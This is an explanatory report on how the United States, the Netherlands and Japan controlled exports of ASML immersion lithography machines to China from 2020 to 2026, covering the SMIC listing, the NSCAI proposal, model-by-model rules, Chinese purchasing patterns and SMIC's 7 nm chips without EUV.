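BIS treated SMIC more leniently than most of the other entities it listed that day. Of the 77 additions, 60 faced a presumption of denial for every item, among them 25 institutes of China's state shipbuilding company and several universities. In the U.S. Department of Commerce (2020) announcement, Secretary Wilbur Ross said the purpose was to stop SMIC from using American technology to achieve advanced chipmaking that would serve the Chinese military. SMIC could continue making older types of chips if officials approved the supplies.

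### Why "uniquely" favored immersion machines

BIS didn't define "uniquely required", so exporters had to guess which tools faced the presumption. Orrick's *The New "Uniquely Required" Standard of U.S. Export Licensing Policy for SMIC* (2021), a law firm's note to clients, starts from the definition of "required" that American export rules already used for technology. Under that definition, technology is required for a level of performance if it is "peculiarly responsible" for achieving that level.

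Orrick gives the example of a car that can go 300 miles an hour. The car needs tires and fuel, but only the engine is peculiarly responsible for the speed, even though it also runs at lower speeds. An engine uniquely required for 300 miles an hour would have to run only at that speed.

By this reasoning, an immersion machine can't be uniquely required for chips at 10 nm and below, because it also prints 28 nm chips. An application to send one to SMIC would therefore get case-by-case review. Read strictly, the test would cover very little of what a fab buys. As Khan (2019) had pointed out in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, even EUV machines can print the coarser patterns of older chips. That may be why BIS named EUV in the rule.

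BIS officials gave conflicting guidance on the rule. According to Orrick, a senior official told industry representatives that BIS would review tools used both above and below 10 nm case by case. On another occasion, the same official said the presumption of denial covered tools that could also make older chips, which would include immersion machines. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020) reports a third version, from a Commerce official who said BIS would use case-by-case review for nodes above 10 nm. The type of review would then depend on what SMIC planned to make with the tool, so officials would have to trust SMIC's account of its plans. Orrick also warned that the other departments involved in licensing could reach their own view and oppose every sale to SMIC.

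The dispute over "uniquely" had limited practical effect on immersion machines because, as Khan had explained two months earlier, putting a company on the Entity List did not extend American jurisdiction over goods made abroad. However the word was interpreted, a Dutch-built machine with too little American content needed no American license. Immersion machines were not on the Dutch control list either, so SMIC could keep buying those below the American content threshold.

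### The licenses that followed

According to its own figures, BIS approved 188 licenses, worth nearly $42 billion, for SMIC's American suppliers from November 2020 to April 2021. It approved more than nine in ten of their applications, a much higher share than for Huawei's suppliers.

The $42 billion overstates the trade because it is the most that suppliers were allowed to ship over the life of the licenses. SMIC's total revenue in 2020 was about $3.9 billion. The period also began about six weeks before the listing. The approval rate is more informative, though it doesn't show that officials ignored the presumption of denial. Such a presumption discourages applications, so most of the approvals were probably for goods reviewed case by case.

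The listing did have some effect. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a later investigation of toolmakers by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that when officials strictly applied restrictions on a named company, that company had more trouble getting controlled goods. It also found that Chinese companies evaded these restrictions by disguising the buyer. A countrywide control is harder to evade this way because a new company name doesn't change the destination.

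### What the commission proposed

Ten weeks after SMIC's listing, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) published its final report. Congress had created the advisory commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it.

NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) recommends that the State and Commerce Departments align American, Dutch and Japanese export policy on high-end chipmaking equipment for China, particularly EUV and ArF immersion machines, which it describes as "capable of producing chips at the 16nm node and below". It proposes that all three countries adopt "a policy of presumptive denial of export licenses" for such equipment. For EUV, the proposed policy would also cover specialized components, such as light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers, and the tools that process the resist.

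| | SMIC rule (December 2020) | Commission's proposal (March 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | SMIC and ten related companies | All buyers in China |
| Countries applying it | United States | United States, Netherlands, Japan |
| Test for presumption of denial | "Uniquely required" for 10 nm and below | "Capable of" 16 nm and below |
| EUV machines | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
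| Immersion machines | Case-by-case review, on Orrick's reading | Presumption of denial |

For immersion machines, the change from "uniquely required" to "capable of" matters more than the change from 10 nm to 16 nm. A machine that can make both old and new chips would face presumptive denial only under the "capable of" wording.

The commission left some doubt about which immersion machines it meant. Its main text treats them as a single class that can make chips at 16 nm and below, but an endnote says that immersion machines can mass-produce 28 nm chips and that "more sophisticated" ones can go below 16 nm. A government could use the endnote to justify controlling only the better models, and from 2023 governments did draw lines between models. But the commission's summary, NSCAI's *Chapter 14*, leaves out the 16 nm figure and names only EUV and immersion equipment, so the proposal is more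 naturally read as covering all immersion machines.

### The commission's reasoning

The commission considered several controls to slow China's military use of AI. It expected controls on AI algorithms to fail because the algorithms were already widely available. It thought sweeping controls on general-purpose chips would hurt American chip companies, possibly enough to leave the United States worse off overall. It saw more promise in controlling chipmaking equipment, because China had bought 29% of the world's imports of it from 2014 to 2018 but had none of the largest or most sophisticated makers. The commission thought that controls on a few essential tools made only by the United States and close allies could have a large effect at "relatively minimal cost".

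The commission expected that China would struggle to develop the most advanced chip production at home, and that its somewhat older production would deteriorate as repairs became harder. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, warned that blocking new sales would not make repairs difficult unless governments also controlled the technical information needed for them, since toolmakers could otherwise keep servicing the machines they had sold. The commission's recommendation lists components for EUV machines but doesn't mention servicing. Khan also expected existing machines to last for years, and saw signs that Chinese fabs were stockpiling.

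The commission's broader aim was for the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in designing and making advanced chips. By Khan's count, SMIC, which made a small number of 14 nm chips, was three generations and about six years behind the companies making 5 nm chips. Those companies were TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. Intel, the most advanced American manufacturer, was at a node it called 10 nm, which was roughly comparable to its rivals' 7 nm. Its lead over SMIC was therefore probably about two generations, barely the margin the commission wanted to keep.

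Export controls alone would not be enough, and the commission paired them with a proposed tax credit for chip investment in the United States. It also drafted an executive order with principles for future controls. Controls should slow competitors, not try to "stop them in their tracks". Before imposing a control, officials should estimate how long a competitor would need to build its own version and what that would cost. The commission's recommendation on lithography includes no such estimate.

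### Khan's analysis, and the cost of each threshold

The commission cited Saif Khan, a researcher at CSET, on which machines can make which chips and which other tools might be worth controlling. Its proposed policy closely resembles the one Khan had been developing for over a year. In an endnote to the 2019 brief, Khan had suggested "presumptive denial" for chipmaking equipment, modeled on Huawei's listing, because officials often granted licenses for equipment that was already controlled. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) argued that China could build advanced fabs only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling it equipment. By January 2021, Khan was recommending a presumption of denial for EUV and immersion machines, among other tools and materials.

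Khan argued for the presumption because officials typically approved exports of chipmaking equipment when they reviewed them case by case, so adding immersion machines to a control list would change little unless the review policy changed too. Khan wanted Congress to check that officials followed the presumption. Khan's policy would apply to Chinese-owned fabs, and governments could exempt existing fabs in China owned by companies from the United States and allied democracies. The commission proposed no such exemption.

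Lithography was the best place to start because each type of lithography machine suits a fairly narrow range of nodes, while many etching and deposition tools work for both old and new chips. A fab that can't get the right lithography machine has no use for the rest of the production line and won't buy it. Three governments could therefore restrain a whole industry by controlling one kind of tool, but American makers of other tools would also lose sales.

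Khan estimated those losses for controls at four thresholds, starting from projected spending of $13.2 billion on fab equipment in China in 2021. Companies from the three countries had 94% of that market and an average gross margin (revenue minus the direct cost of the goods, as a share of revenue) of 45%. Khan assumed that sales would stay depressed for two years and multiplied the result by the share of spending that went to fabs below each threshold. For 28 nm that share was 56.4%, so the estimated loss was 13.2 × 0.94 × 0.45 × 2 × 0.564, or $6.3 billion.

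| Chips at or below | Equipment that matters most | Chinese spending affected, 2021 | Gross margin lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | Mainly immersion machines | $9.6 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 28 nm | Immersion machines, tools for new materials | $7.5 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 16 nm | Tools for new transistor shapes | $1.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 5 nm | EUV machines | None | Minimal |

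The commission named 16 nm, where the cost is under $1 billion. But a presumption of denial for all of China would also affect fabs making 28 nm to 45 nm chips, which are most of the fabs that would lose access to immersion machines. If officials refused most applications, the losses would be closer to $6 billion or $8 billion. "Relatively minimal cost" is therefore a doubtful description of the commission's rule, though it would be fair for a rule that let mature-chip fabs keep buying the machines.

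### Objections over mature chips

*The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security* (Layton, 2020) sorted the American debate into three camps: no restrictions, a balanced approach, and separating the two countries' technology industries. The commission presented its proposal as targeted, which would put it in the middle camp, but on immersion machines it went further than many in that camp did.

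For example, *The Debate Over Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment to China*, published in the newsletter semiliterate, also supported keeping China about two generations behind and working with the Netherlands and Japan. But it favored controls on particular firms, such as SMIC, over controls on whole categories of equipment. Targeting particular firms would leave makers of ordinary chips unaffected.

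In the first quarter of 2020, SMIC earned 1.3% of its revenue from 14 nm chips and 6.5% from 28 nm chips, according to figures cited by Khan. The remaining 92% came from other products, nearly all of them older chips. Strict controls on SMIC would therefore mostly restrict its production of older chips, while lenient ones would let it equip its small advanced line with machines ordered for its older lines.

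Khan did consider a way to separate the two for tools other than lithography. Governments could refuse sales to fabs working at 16 nm or below and approve sales to older ones. Khan thought mature fabs were unlikely to pass their equipment on, because the machines are delicate and room-sized, the manufacturer usually helps install them, and there was no known case of diversion in China. As a further safeguard, governments could require inspections or refuse licenses to any company that owned an advanced fab.

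The same reasoning would support selling immersion machines to mature fabs under case-by-case review, so it weakened the argument for a blanket presumption. That reasoning now looks weaker, because by 2025 Dean Ball was telling Congress that Chinese buyers did divert such machines.

### Lost sales

Khan put China's share of revenue at 15% for ASML, 28% for Nikon and 30% for the American toolmaker Applied Materials. Critics also worried that companies would move operations to countries without controls, as American satellite makers had done.

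Khan argued that the losses would be temporary because the world needs a certain number of chips. If China didn't build the fabs to make them, companies in the United States, Taiwan or South Korea would, and they would buy much the same equipment. The commission made a similar argument in an endnote, adding that it would matter to allied governments whose companies stood to lose. Khan also proposed giving companies in all the participating countries public research money equal to their lost gross margin.

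This answer is plausible for advanced chips, which customers would still need to buy from someone. It is weaker for purchases that depended on Chinese subsidies, since others might not build those fabs. Khan conceded that the subsidies encouraged extra purchases, and the two years of depressed sales were an assumption. Agreement was stronger that the United States should not act alone. Khan cited a Boston Consulting Group study that predicted broad controls would seriously harm the American chip industry if the United States imposed them unilaterally.

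The Semiconductor Industry Association applauded the proposal for $35 billion in federal support in *AI Commission Calls for Federal Investments in Semiconductor Manufacturing and Research* (2021), published the same day as the commission's report. Van Gerven's article in the Dutch trade press led with the threat to ASML. The difference is unsurprising, since the subsidies would go largely to companies in the United States and the lithography sales at risk were mostly Dutch.

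### A push toward self-reliance

Cutting off foreign machines would give China a stronger reason to build its own. Khan expected China to respond with more subsidies, more recruitment of foreign engineers and more hacking, but argued that it was already trying to replace foreign suppliers and spending about $15 billion a year on its chip industry. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* later also found that China's ambition to do without foreign equipment long predated the expanded American controls. The controls therefore didn't create that ambition, but they could still have made Chinese fabs more willing to buy inferior domestic machines, and willing buyers are what a new toolmaker needs most.

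In 2021, Khan estimated that China would need at least a decade to build commercial EUV machines and might never succeed. The main obstacle was know-how that engineers learn on the job and can't copy from blueprints. The timeline for immersion machines was less certain. The Chinese company SMEE planned to introduce one soon, but Khan expected it to process less than a third as many wafers as the leading models and to need years of further work before a fab could rely on it.

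Khan also saw a risk in controlling lithography alone, because China could then concentrate its subsidies on that one problem while importing everything else. Controlling all the essential tools at once would force China to solve many problems in parallel. The commission put off controls on most other tools until it could see how existing controls had worked and whether the Netherlands and Japan would cooperate.

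China could also retaliate. It supplied 80% of American rare earth imports and half of American gallium imports, a metal required for some specialized chips. Khan judged drastic retaliation unlikely because it would drive business out of China. China did restrict gallium exports in 2023, after the United States and its allies tightened their controls.

All these answers assumed that the three governments would act together, and Khan acknowledged that the Dutch might not. In that case, the United States and Japan could control other essential tools, but those controls would be more complicated and China would probably overcome them sooner.

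## 2022 to 2024: controls on immersion machines, model by model

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands tightened their controls on chipmaking equipment between October 2022 and December 2024. ASML's newer immersion models came to need a license for any buyer in China, while fabs that said they made mature chips could still buy the older NXT:1970i and 1980i. None of the three countries adopted the commission's proposal to presume denial for every immersion machine bound for China.

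| In force from | Government | Immersion machines affected | Buyers in China | Review policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | No particular model; American parts and staff | Advanced fabs | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned fabs |
| July 2023 | Japan | Advanced models | All | Individual assessment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | NXT:2000i and later | All | Case by case |
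| November 2023 | United States | NXT:1970i and 1980i | Advanced fabs | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned fabs |
| September 2024 | Netherlands, taking over from the United States | NXT:1970i and 1980i | In practice, advanced fabs | Case by case |
| December 2024 | United States | NXT:1970i and 1980i, unless shipped from an exempt country such as the Netherlands | 16 designated organizations | Varies by organization |

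### October 2022: advanced fabs, but not lithography

Under the American rule of October 7, 2022, anyone who knowingly sent goods under American jurisdiction to a Chinese fab making advanced chips needed a license. BIS counted three kinds of chip as advanced: logic chips (such as processors) at 16 or 14 nm and below, DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, and NAND flash (storage memory) with 128 or more layers. Officials would presume denial for Chinese-owned fabs and review applications case by case for fabs whose owners came from the United States or a friendly country.

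The rule also listed tools that needed a license for any buyer in China, but these were machines for depositing films. A Dutch immersion machine still needed an American license only if American parts made up more than 25% of its value, even if it was going to SMIC's most advanced line.

The rule did affect ASML through its American staff. American citizens and residents needed a license to install or service equipment at advanced fabs, regardless of who built it. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) lifted this restriction for Americans working for companies based in allied countries, partly because the restriction discouraged those companies from hiring Americans.

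BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule that concerned chipmaking equipment. Many of the commenting companies and associations supported the rule's aims but warned that a unilateral control would lead foreign toolmakers to redesign their products without American parts. BIS replied that the matter was too urgent to wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement. The commenters had a strong case on lithography, though, because immersion machines come from the Netherlands and Japan.

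### 2023: Japan and the Netherlands control the newer models

The Biden administration therefore asked Japan and the Netherlands to change their own rules. The resulting controls didn't fully match the American ones, but CSIS judged them important because they kept Dutch and Japanese companies from selling China what American companies no longer could.

Japan's controls took effect on July 23, 2023. They cover 23 types of equipment, including advanced immersion machines, and apply to the whole of China, although they aren't specific to China. Japan's trade ministry assesses each application individually. The lithography controls affected few sales, since Nikon sold only 11 immersion machines worldwide in the year to March 2024. But without them, Nikon could have offered Chinese fabs a substitute for ASML's best models.

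The Dutch rule took effect on September 1, 2023. According to an ASML announcement republished by TechPowerUp, the company needed a Dutch license for every shipment of the NXT:2000i and later immersion models, and the government decided applications case by case. The control applied countrywide, so ASML needed a license to ship to mature-chip fabs as well as to SMIC.

Under case-by-case review, the Dutch government licensed shipments of the 2050i and 2100i for the rest of 2023, but ASML warned Chinese customers not to expect these machines from 2024, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. Shortly before the year ended, the government withdrew part of an existing license. According to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), published on January 1, this affected a small number of customers in China. Even so, it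 gave every Chinese buyer a reason to take delivery early, because the government could still block an approved order before the machine shipped.

### Two tests for a machine

In October 2023 BIS rewrote its list entry for lithography. An immersion machine now had to meet two tests to be controlled, one for resolution and one for overlay.

The resolution test uses the Rayleigh formula with k1, which the rule calls K, fixed at the physical minimum of 0.25. A machine meets the test if the result, its "minimum resolvable feature size", is 45 nm or less. An immersion machine meets it at 35.7 nm (0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35), while a dry ArF machine, at 51.9 nm, falls outside the control.

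The older Wassenaar formula used a K of 0.35, which left immersion machines just outside the same limit. To reach 45 nm on that formula, a machine would need a numerical aperture of 1.50, more than water allows. With the new K of 0.25, it needs only 1.07, which every modern immersion machine exceeds and no dry machine can reach.

BIS then sorts immersion machines by dedicated chuck overlay, which compares two patterns from the same machine. Machines with a maximum value of 1.50 nm or less fall into a stricter band, and those above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm fall into a looser one. The entry does not cover machines above 2.40 nm.

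| Machine | Minimum resolvable feature | Overlay | Result in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry ArF | 51.9 nm | Not relevant | Outside |
| NXT:1950i | 35.7 nm | 3 nm | Outside |
| NXT:1970i and 1980i | 35.7 nm | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | Looser band |
| NXT:2000i | 35.7 nm | 1.4 nm | Stricter band |
| NXT:2050i | 35.7 nm | 1 nm | Stricter band |

The 1980i is hard to classify. The 1.2 nm error that ASML announced for the 1980Di would put it in the stricter band, but ASML's later statements link the 1970i and 1980i to a paragraph of the American regulations that applies only to the looser band. The most likely explanation is that the rule uses the maximum error in the machine's specification, not the best result ASML had demonstrated. Whether a machine needs a license for all of China can therefore depend on a few tenths of a nanometer and on which figure is used.

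Older machines in the looser band can meet the 2.5 nm overlay budget for a 7 nm process, at least when the same machine prints both layers, so the 1.50 nm line has little to do with whether a machine can print 7 nm chips. The stricter band covers the machines best suited to processes more advanced than 7 nm.

### How the looser band became a control on named fabs

The American list required a license to send machines in either band to any buyer in China, Macau or the other countries under a US arms embargo. But most Dutch machines still fell below the 25% threshold for American content, so the requirement did not apply to them.

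BIS dealt with this by cutting the threshold to zero for the looser band, so a single American part could bring a Dutch 1980i under American rules. The zero threshold applied only if the machine was for developing or producing advanced chips and the exporting country had no equivalent control of its own. For sales to mature-chip fabs, the ordinary 25% threshold still applied, and ASML could normally ship without an American license.

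A countrywide entry on the list therefore worked as a control on particular fabs. ASML discussed the scope with American officials and announced in January 2024 that the new rules restricted certain immersion machines "for a limited number of advanced production facilities". Officials would presume denial of a license for a Chinese-owned fab of that kind.

BIS did this deliberately, describing its method as a "scalpel approach" that should leave ordinary trade alone. It deleted the phrase "capable of" from the entries for deposition tools because those words might cover equipment for older chips. In the lithography entry, it kept "capability" and relied on the buyer's intended use to avoid restricting fabs that make older chips. BIS thus accepted the commission's test of capability but restricted sales to only some buyers.

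Members of the Dutch parliament asked what the American move meant for their country's sovereignty. ASML now needed Dutch licenses for its newer immersion machines and American licenses for older machines going to advanced fabs.

### September 2024: the Netherlands takes over

The American rule's zero threshold didn't apply to exports from a country that had its own export controls on the machines. The Dutch government used this exemption on September 7, 2024. According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), the company would apply for licenses for the 1970i and 1980i in the Netherlands instead of the United States.

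ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances. Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Expands Chip Equipment Controls ASML Expects No Impact* (2024) reports that the Dutch requirement covered only a small part of the affected companies' products. ASML's forecast suggests that it did not expect to lose its sales of 1980i machines to mature fabs.

The review policy became more lenient. American officials had presumed denial for a Chinese-owned advanced fab, while Dutch officials judged each sale on its merits. The Dutch government could still refuse every application, as it has with EUV machines, but the United States had given up a published presumption of denial in return for an ally's willingness to administer the control itself.

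### December 2024: a wider American claim, and an exemption

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed authority over far more foreign equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS argued that lithography machines depend on American technology because they contain integrated circuits, and nearly every fab that makes such circuits uses some American tools. It told exporters to assume that a machine containing even one chip might be covered.

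BIS used this argument in two new foreign direct product rules. The first applied to any buyer in China and covered the most advanced equipment, including EUV machines and immersion machines in the stricter band. The second covered a wider range of equipment, but only for organizations with a new "Footnote 5" mark on the Entity List. BIS added 140 organizations to the list at the same time, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules to Restrict Development*. Only 16 entries received the mark, nine of them new and seven already listed, according to Torres Trade Law's *New Rules Further Restrict Chinas Access to Semiconductor Technology*.

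BIS then exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. ASML could keep shipping a 1980i from the Netherlands to China without an American license, even to one of the 16 Footnote 5 organizations, as long as it had any Dutch license it needed. It could still need an American license to supply one of those organizations if it sent the machine from a country that was not exempt or transferred one within China.

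The same rule moved the looser overlay band to a new list entry, 3B993, which BIS uses against particular listed fabs. The entry also covers any product designed to raise an immersion machine's output by more than 1%, or about three wafers an hour for a machine that runs at 275. It also covers equipment that measures a wafer's shape before exposure so that the immersion machine can align its pattern better. Without these controls, an upgraded 1980i could have come closer in performance to the models that China could no longer buy.

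### The same machine on two sides of a wall

The American control on the 1980i applied to a "facility", which BIS interpreted as a single building. By the end of 2024, a Chinese company barred from buying the machine for a building where it made advanced chips could therefore still order it for older production in the building next door.

BIS recognized this weakness, and in December 2024 it told exporters to be suspicious if a fab for older chips was physically connected to one for advanced chips, since wafers could pass between them. Exporters had to treat the two as one facility unless they could show that the destination made no advanced chips. The warning didn't cover nearby fabs that weren't physically connected. BIS also added a warning about customers that shared senior managers or engineers with a company on the Entity List.

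The House Select Committee on the CCP reported on the problem in October 2025 after an eleven-month investigation. It obtained sales data from five toolmakers: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. It named SMIC South, where SMIC has its 7 nm lines, as an example of a fab that could not freely buy the 1980i. Other Chinese fabs could buy the same machine for what they described as older production.

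A restricted company could also share an owner with an unrestricted one. CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, is on a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies, and four of the five toolmakers sold to it. All five sold to CXJD, which has the same ultimate owner but was not on any American list. The committee concluded that the two companies supported each other's work.

Between 2023 and 2024, Lam Research's sales to Chinese companies already under restriction fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that the United States would restrict only later, by February 2025, rose by about $2 billion. This suggests that purchases can move quickly from one company to another, although Lam sells etching and deposition tools, not lithography machines, and the committee wrote only that Lam "may have" redirected sales. Still, officials who restrict exports to named companies have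 to identify each new company before it finishes equipping itself, and they seem to have acted too late in this case.

Listing a company didn't always stop sales to it. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 American licenses to supply SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 110, denied 22 and returned 32, and 32 were still pending. Most of the applications were probably for equipment to make older chips, which the 2020 rule for SMIC left to case-by-case review.

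The controls also restricted American companies more than foreign ones. In 2024 the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were then on a US restricted list, while ASML sold $2.98 billion. The committee didn't accuse ASML of breaking any law. Some lists concern investment or military contracts and don't restrict exports, and most of ASML's shipments fall under Dutch rules.

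In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of the public had warned BIS that Chinese fabs could resell equipment, or a whole production line, to makers of military products. BIS answered that such transfers already needed permission and that exporters usually have staff on site to help run the machines. These safeguards offer some protection against a fab moving a 1980i to another building, but less against a fab keeping the machine in place and starting to print finer chips, which the committee considered just as much of a risk.

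BIS accepted these gaps to avoid disrupting global supplies of ordinary chips, though it admitted that such narrow controls "tend to be more complex than broader controls". The committee thought the tradeoff was not worth it and recommended countrywide controls on older immersion machines as well.

### China's purchases

While the rules tightened, China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from about a quarter to more than two thirds. The committee calculated these shares from the number of machines sold:

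| China's share of ASML's unit sales | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion machines | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry machines | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

ASML sold 129 immersion machines in 2024, so a 70% share for China would be about 90. China bought roughly 247 of the 418 machines of all types that ASML sold that year.

China's share is smaller by revenue than by number of machines, because EUV machines are expensive and China can't buy them. China provided 36% of ASML's revenue in 2024 and 24% in the first quarter of 2025. ASML's chief executive expected China to account for slightly more than 25% of the company's machine sales in all of 2025. The 70% figure is therefore accurate as a measure of how many machines reached Chinese fabs, but it overstates ASML's dependence on China.

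Chinese buyers also changed models. Their orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero once the Dutch controls took hold, while their orders for the 1980i, the best machine still available to them, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

### Old orders, mature chips or stockpiling

Some of the toolmakers told the committee that their sales to China surged because customers elsewhere cut their investment in 2023, which freed capacity to fill a backlog of orders that Chinese customers had placed in 2021 and 2022. On this account, much of the demand came from China's expanding production of mature chips. The committee didn't identify the toolmakers, but the explanation would fit ASML, whose sales to China followed the same pattern.

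Sales of dry machines support the second half of that argument. China's share of ASML's dry sales also rose, from 36% to 64%, and a rush to build 7 nm lines wouldn't explain that, because dry machines can't print the finest layers of an advanced chip. China was evidently buying equipment for mature fabs on a very large scale, and many of the immersion machines must have gone to those fabs.

The backlog explains less, though it may account for many of the deliveries in 2023. The committee's wording suggests that its figures for the 1980i refer to new orders. If so, deliveries of old orders can't explain why the figures nearly tripled in 2024. A backlog also doesn't rule out stockpiling, because fabs may have placed the original orders early for fear of controls.

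CSIS considered stockpiling the most likely reason for the toolmakers' strong sales in China. The American government had announced in 2022 that it would update its controls every year, so Chinese fabs knew that more restrictions were coming and could buy ahead of them. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" what they already had. The next month an executive at Lam said Chinese customers were building up inventory. CSIS inferred that many of the machines were still waiting for installation. A fab that needed a machine for current production would have had little reason to store it.

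These statements are fairly good evidence because toolmakers have no obvious motive to tell investors that a boom is about to end. The fall in ASML's revenue from China in early 2025 is less useful because sales would have dropped whether Chinese fabs had finished stockpiling or ASML had finished clearing its backlog.

Stockpiling also weakens later rules. Under the American rule of December 2024, moving a machine from a warehouse in China to the fab it was always meant for doesn't count as a transfer, so the rule's transfer provisions don't require a new license. A fab that took delivery before a deadline could install the machine afterward. A presumption of denial on new sales wouldn't stop this unless governments also restricted installation and other servicing.

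The committee wrote that ASML's best immersion models could be used for 5 nm chips and in some cases 3 nm chips. ASML replied that this was possible only with advanced deposition and etching tools, and that the share of working chips would probably be too low to justify the cost. ASML did not make that argument about the 7 nm chips that SMIC was already making for Huawei.

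## 2020 to 2026: what Chinese fabs made with immersion machines

Without EUV machines, SMIC has sold 7 nm chips since 2022, and by late 2025 it could pack transistors as densely as a TSMC process that uses EUV. Its chips cost more to make than TSMC's, a smaller share of them work, and TSMC has since moved on to much denser processes.

### What the teardowns found

SMIC says little about its advanced processes. Most of what outsiders know comes from laboratories that buy Huawei phones, slice up the chips and measure them under electron microscopes.

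Huawei is a useful test case because both TSMC and SMIC have made its chips. TSMC made its best phone chips until late 2020, when American controls ended the arrangement. Huawei then bought phone chips from the American company Qualcomm until 2023, when it introduced the Kirin 9000S, its own design made by SMIC.

| Year | Newest process at SMIC | Newest process at TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14 nm | 5 nm (N5), used for Huawei's Kirin 9000 |
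| 2022 | First 7 nm chips (N+1) | 4 nm, an improved version of N5 |
| 2023 | Second-generation 7 nm (N+2), used for the Kirin 9000S | 3 nm |
| 2025 | Third-generation 7 nm (N+3), used for the Kirin 9030 | 3 nm, with 2 nm starting |

Before analysts took apart the Kirin 9030 chip, observers disagreed about whether SMIC had reached 5 nm. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), by TechInsights, a Canadian company that specializes in chip teardowns, concluded that N+3 was a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7 nm process and still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

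The most detailed public measurements come from a laboratory run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) compares the Kirin 9030 with a cheap phone chip that TSMC made on N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV. It gives a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimeter for SMIC and 107.7 million for TSMC. TSMC's N3P, one of the processes used for leading phones by then, reaches about 224 million.

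The same measurements show that SMIC used multipatterning, which it needs for lines less than about 78 nm apart because an immersion machine can't print them in one exposure.

| Structure | Pitch on SMIC N+3 | Pitch on TSMC N6 | Probable method at SMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins (the raised strips that form transistors) | about 32 nm | 34 nm | Quadrupling |
| Lowest layer of wires | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm | Quadrupling |
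| Second layer of wires | 38 nm | 57 nm | Doubling |
| Third layer of wires | 40 nm | about 40 nm | Doubling |

For the fins, SMIC apparently prints temporary lines 128 nm apart and applies the self-aligned process twice, which gives a spacing of 128 ÷ 4 = 32 nm. TSMC doesn't need quadrupling for any of the wires on N6. SMIC also saved space through layout, for instance by placing electrical contacts above the working part of the transistor instead of beside it.

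SMIC places its lowest wires closer together than Intel does in laptop chips made on its newest process, 18A, where the spacing is 36 nm. STEEL Team and colleagues use this comparison in their title but call it cherry-picked. Intel supplies power from the back of the chip, so it doesn't need such tightly spaced wires on the front, and its densest 18A layout fits far more transistors into the same area than SMIC's process does.

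Density is also a poor guide to speed or battery life. The Kirin 9030 performs about as well as the best Android phone chips of three years earlier. Its fastest processor core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more work on integer tasks with 1 watt. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's designs, which are some generations behind. The newer process did let Huawei fit another processor core, two more graphics units and larger caches into nearly the same area as the previous chip.

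### Extra exposures, extra weeks and lower yield

The American Enterprise Institute counts more than 80 lithography steps in making a 7 nm chip. Most are coarse enough for one exposure, but about a dozen critical layers need two to four immersion exposures each. ASML's technology chief, Martin van den Brink, had predicted in eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML* that some 7 nm layers would need as many as 13 passes without EUV. His figure may have been higher because ASML sells EUV machines, or because it assumed less use of self-aligned patterning, which needs fewer exposures.

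If a single EUV exposure could replace the two to four immersion exposures on each critical layer, SMIC is making 12 to 36 extra passes per wafer. After each pass, the fab has to develop the resist, etch, clean and inspect. At a day per pass, which is a rough guess, that would add two to five weeks to each wafer's production.

The extra defects that come with multipatterning do the most damage to large chips. A simple model assumes that defects fall at random across the wafer:

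yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

A die is the piece of silicon that carries one chip, or part of one. Epoch AI, a research organization, assumes for illustration that a 137 mm² Kirin phone chip has a yield of 70%. The formula then gives 0.26 defects per square centimeter. At that rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work.

This probably explains why Huawei moved to smaller dies in its Ascend AI processors. The Ascend 910C, its best model of 2025, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950, which followed in 2026, has two of about 400 mm². At the same 0.26 defects per cm², the smaller die raises yield from 18% to 35%. A standard 300 mm wafer holds about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones, so working dies per wafer rise from 14 to about 50, enough for 7 chips of the old design or 25 of the new.

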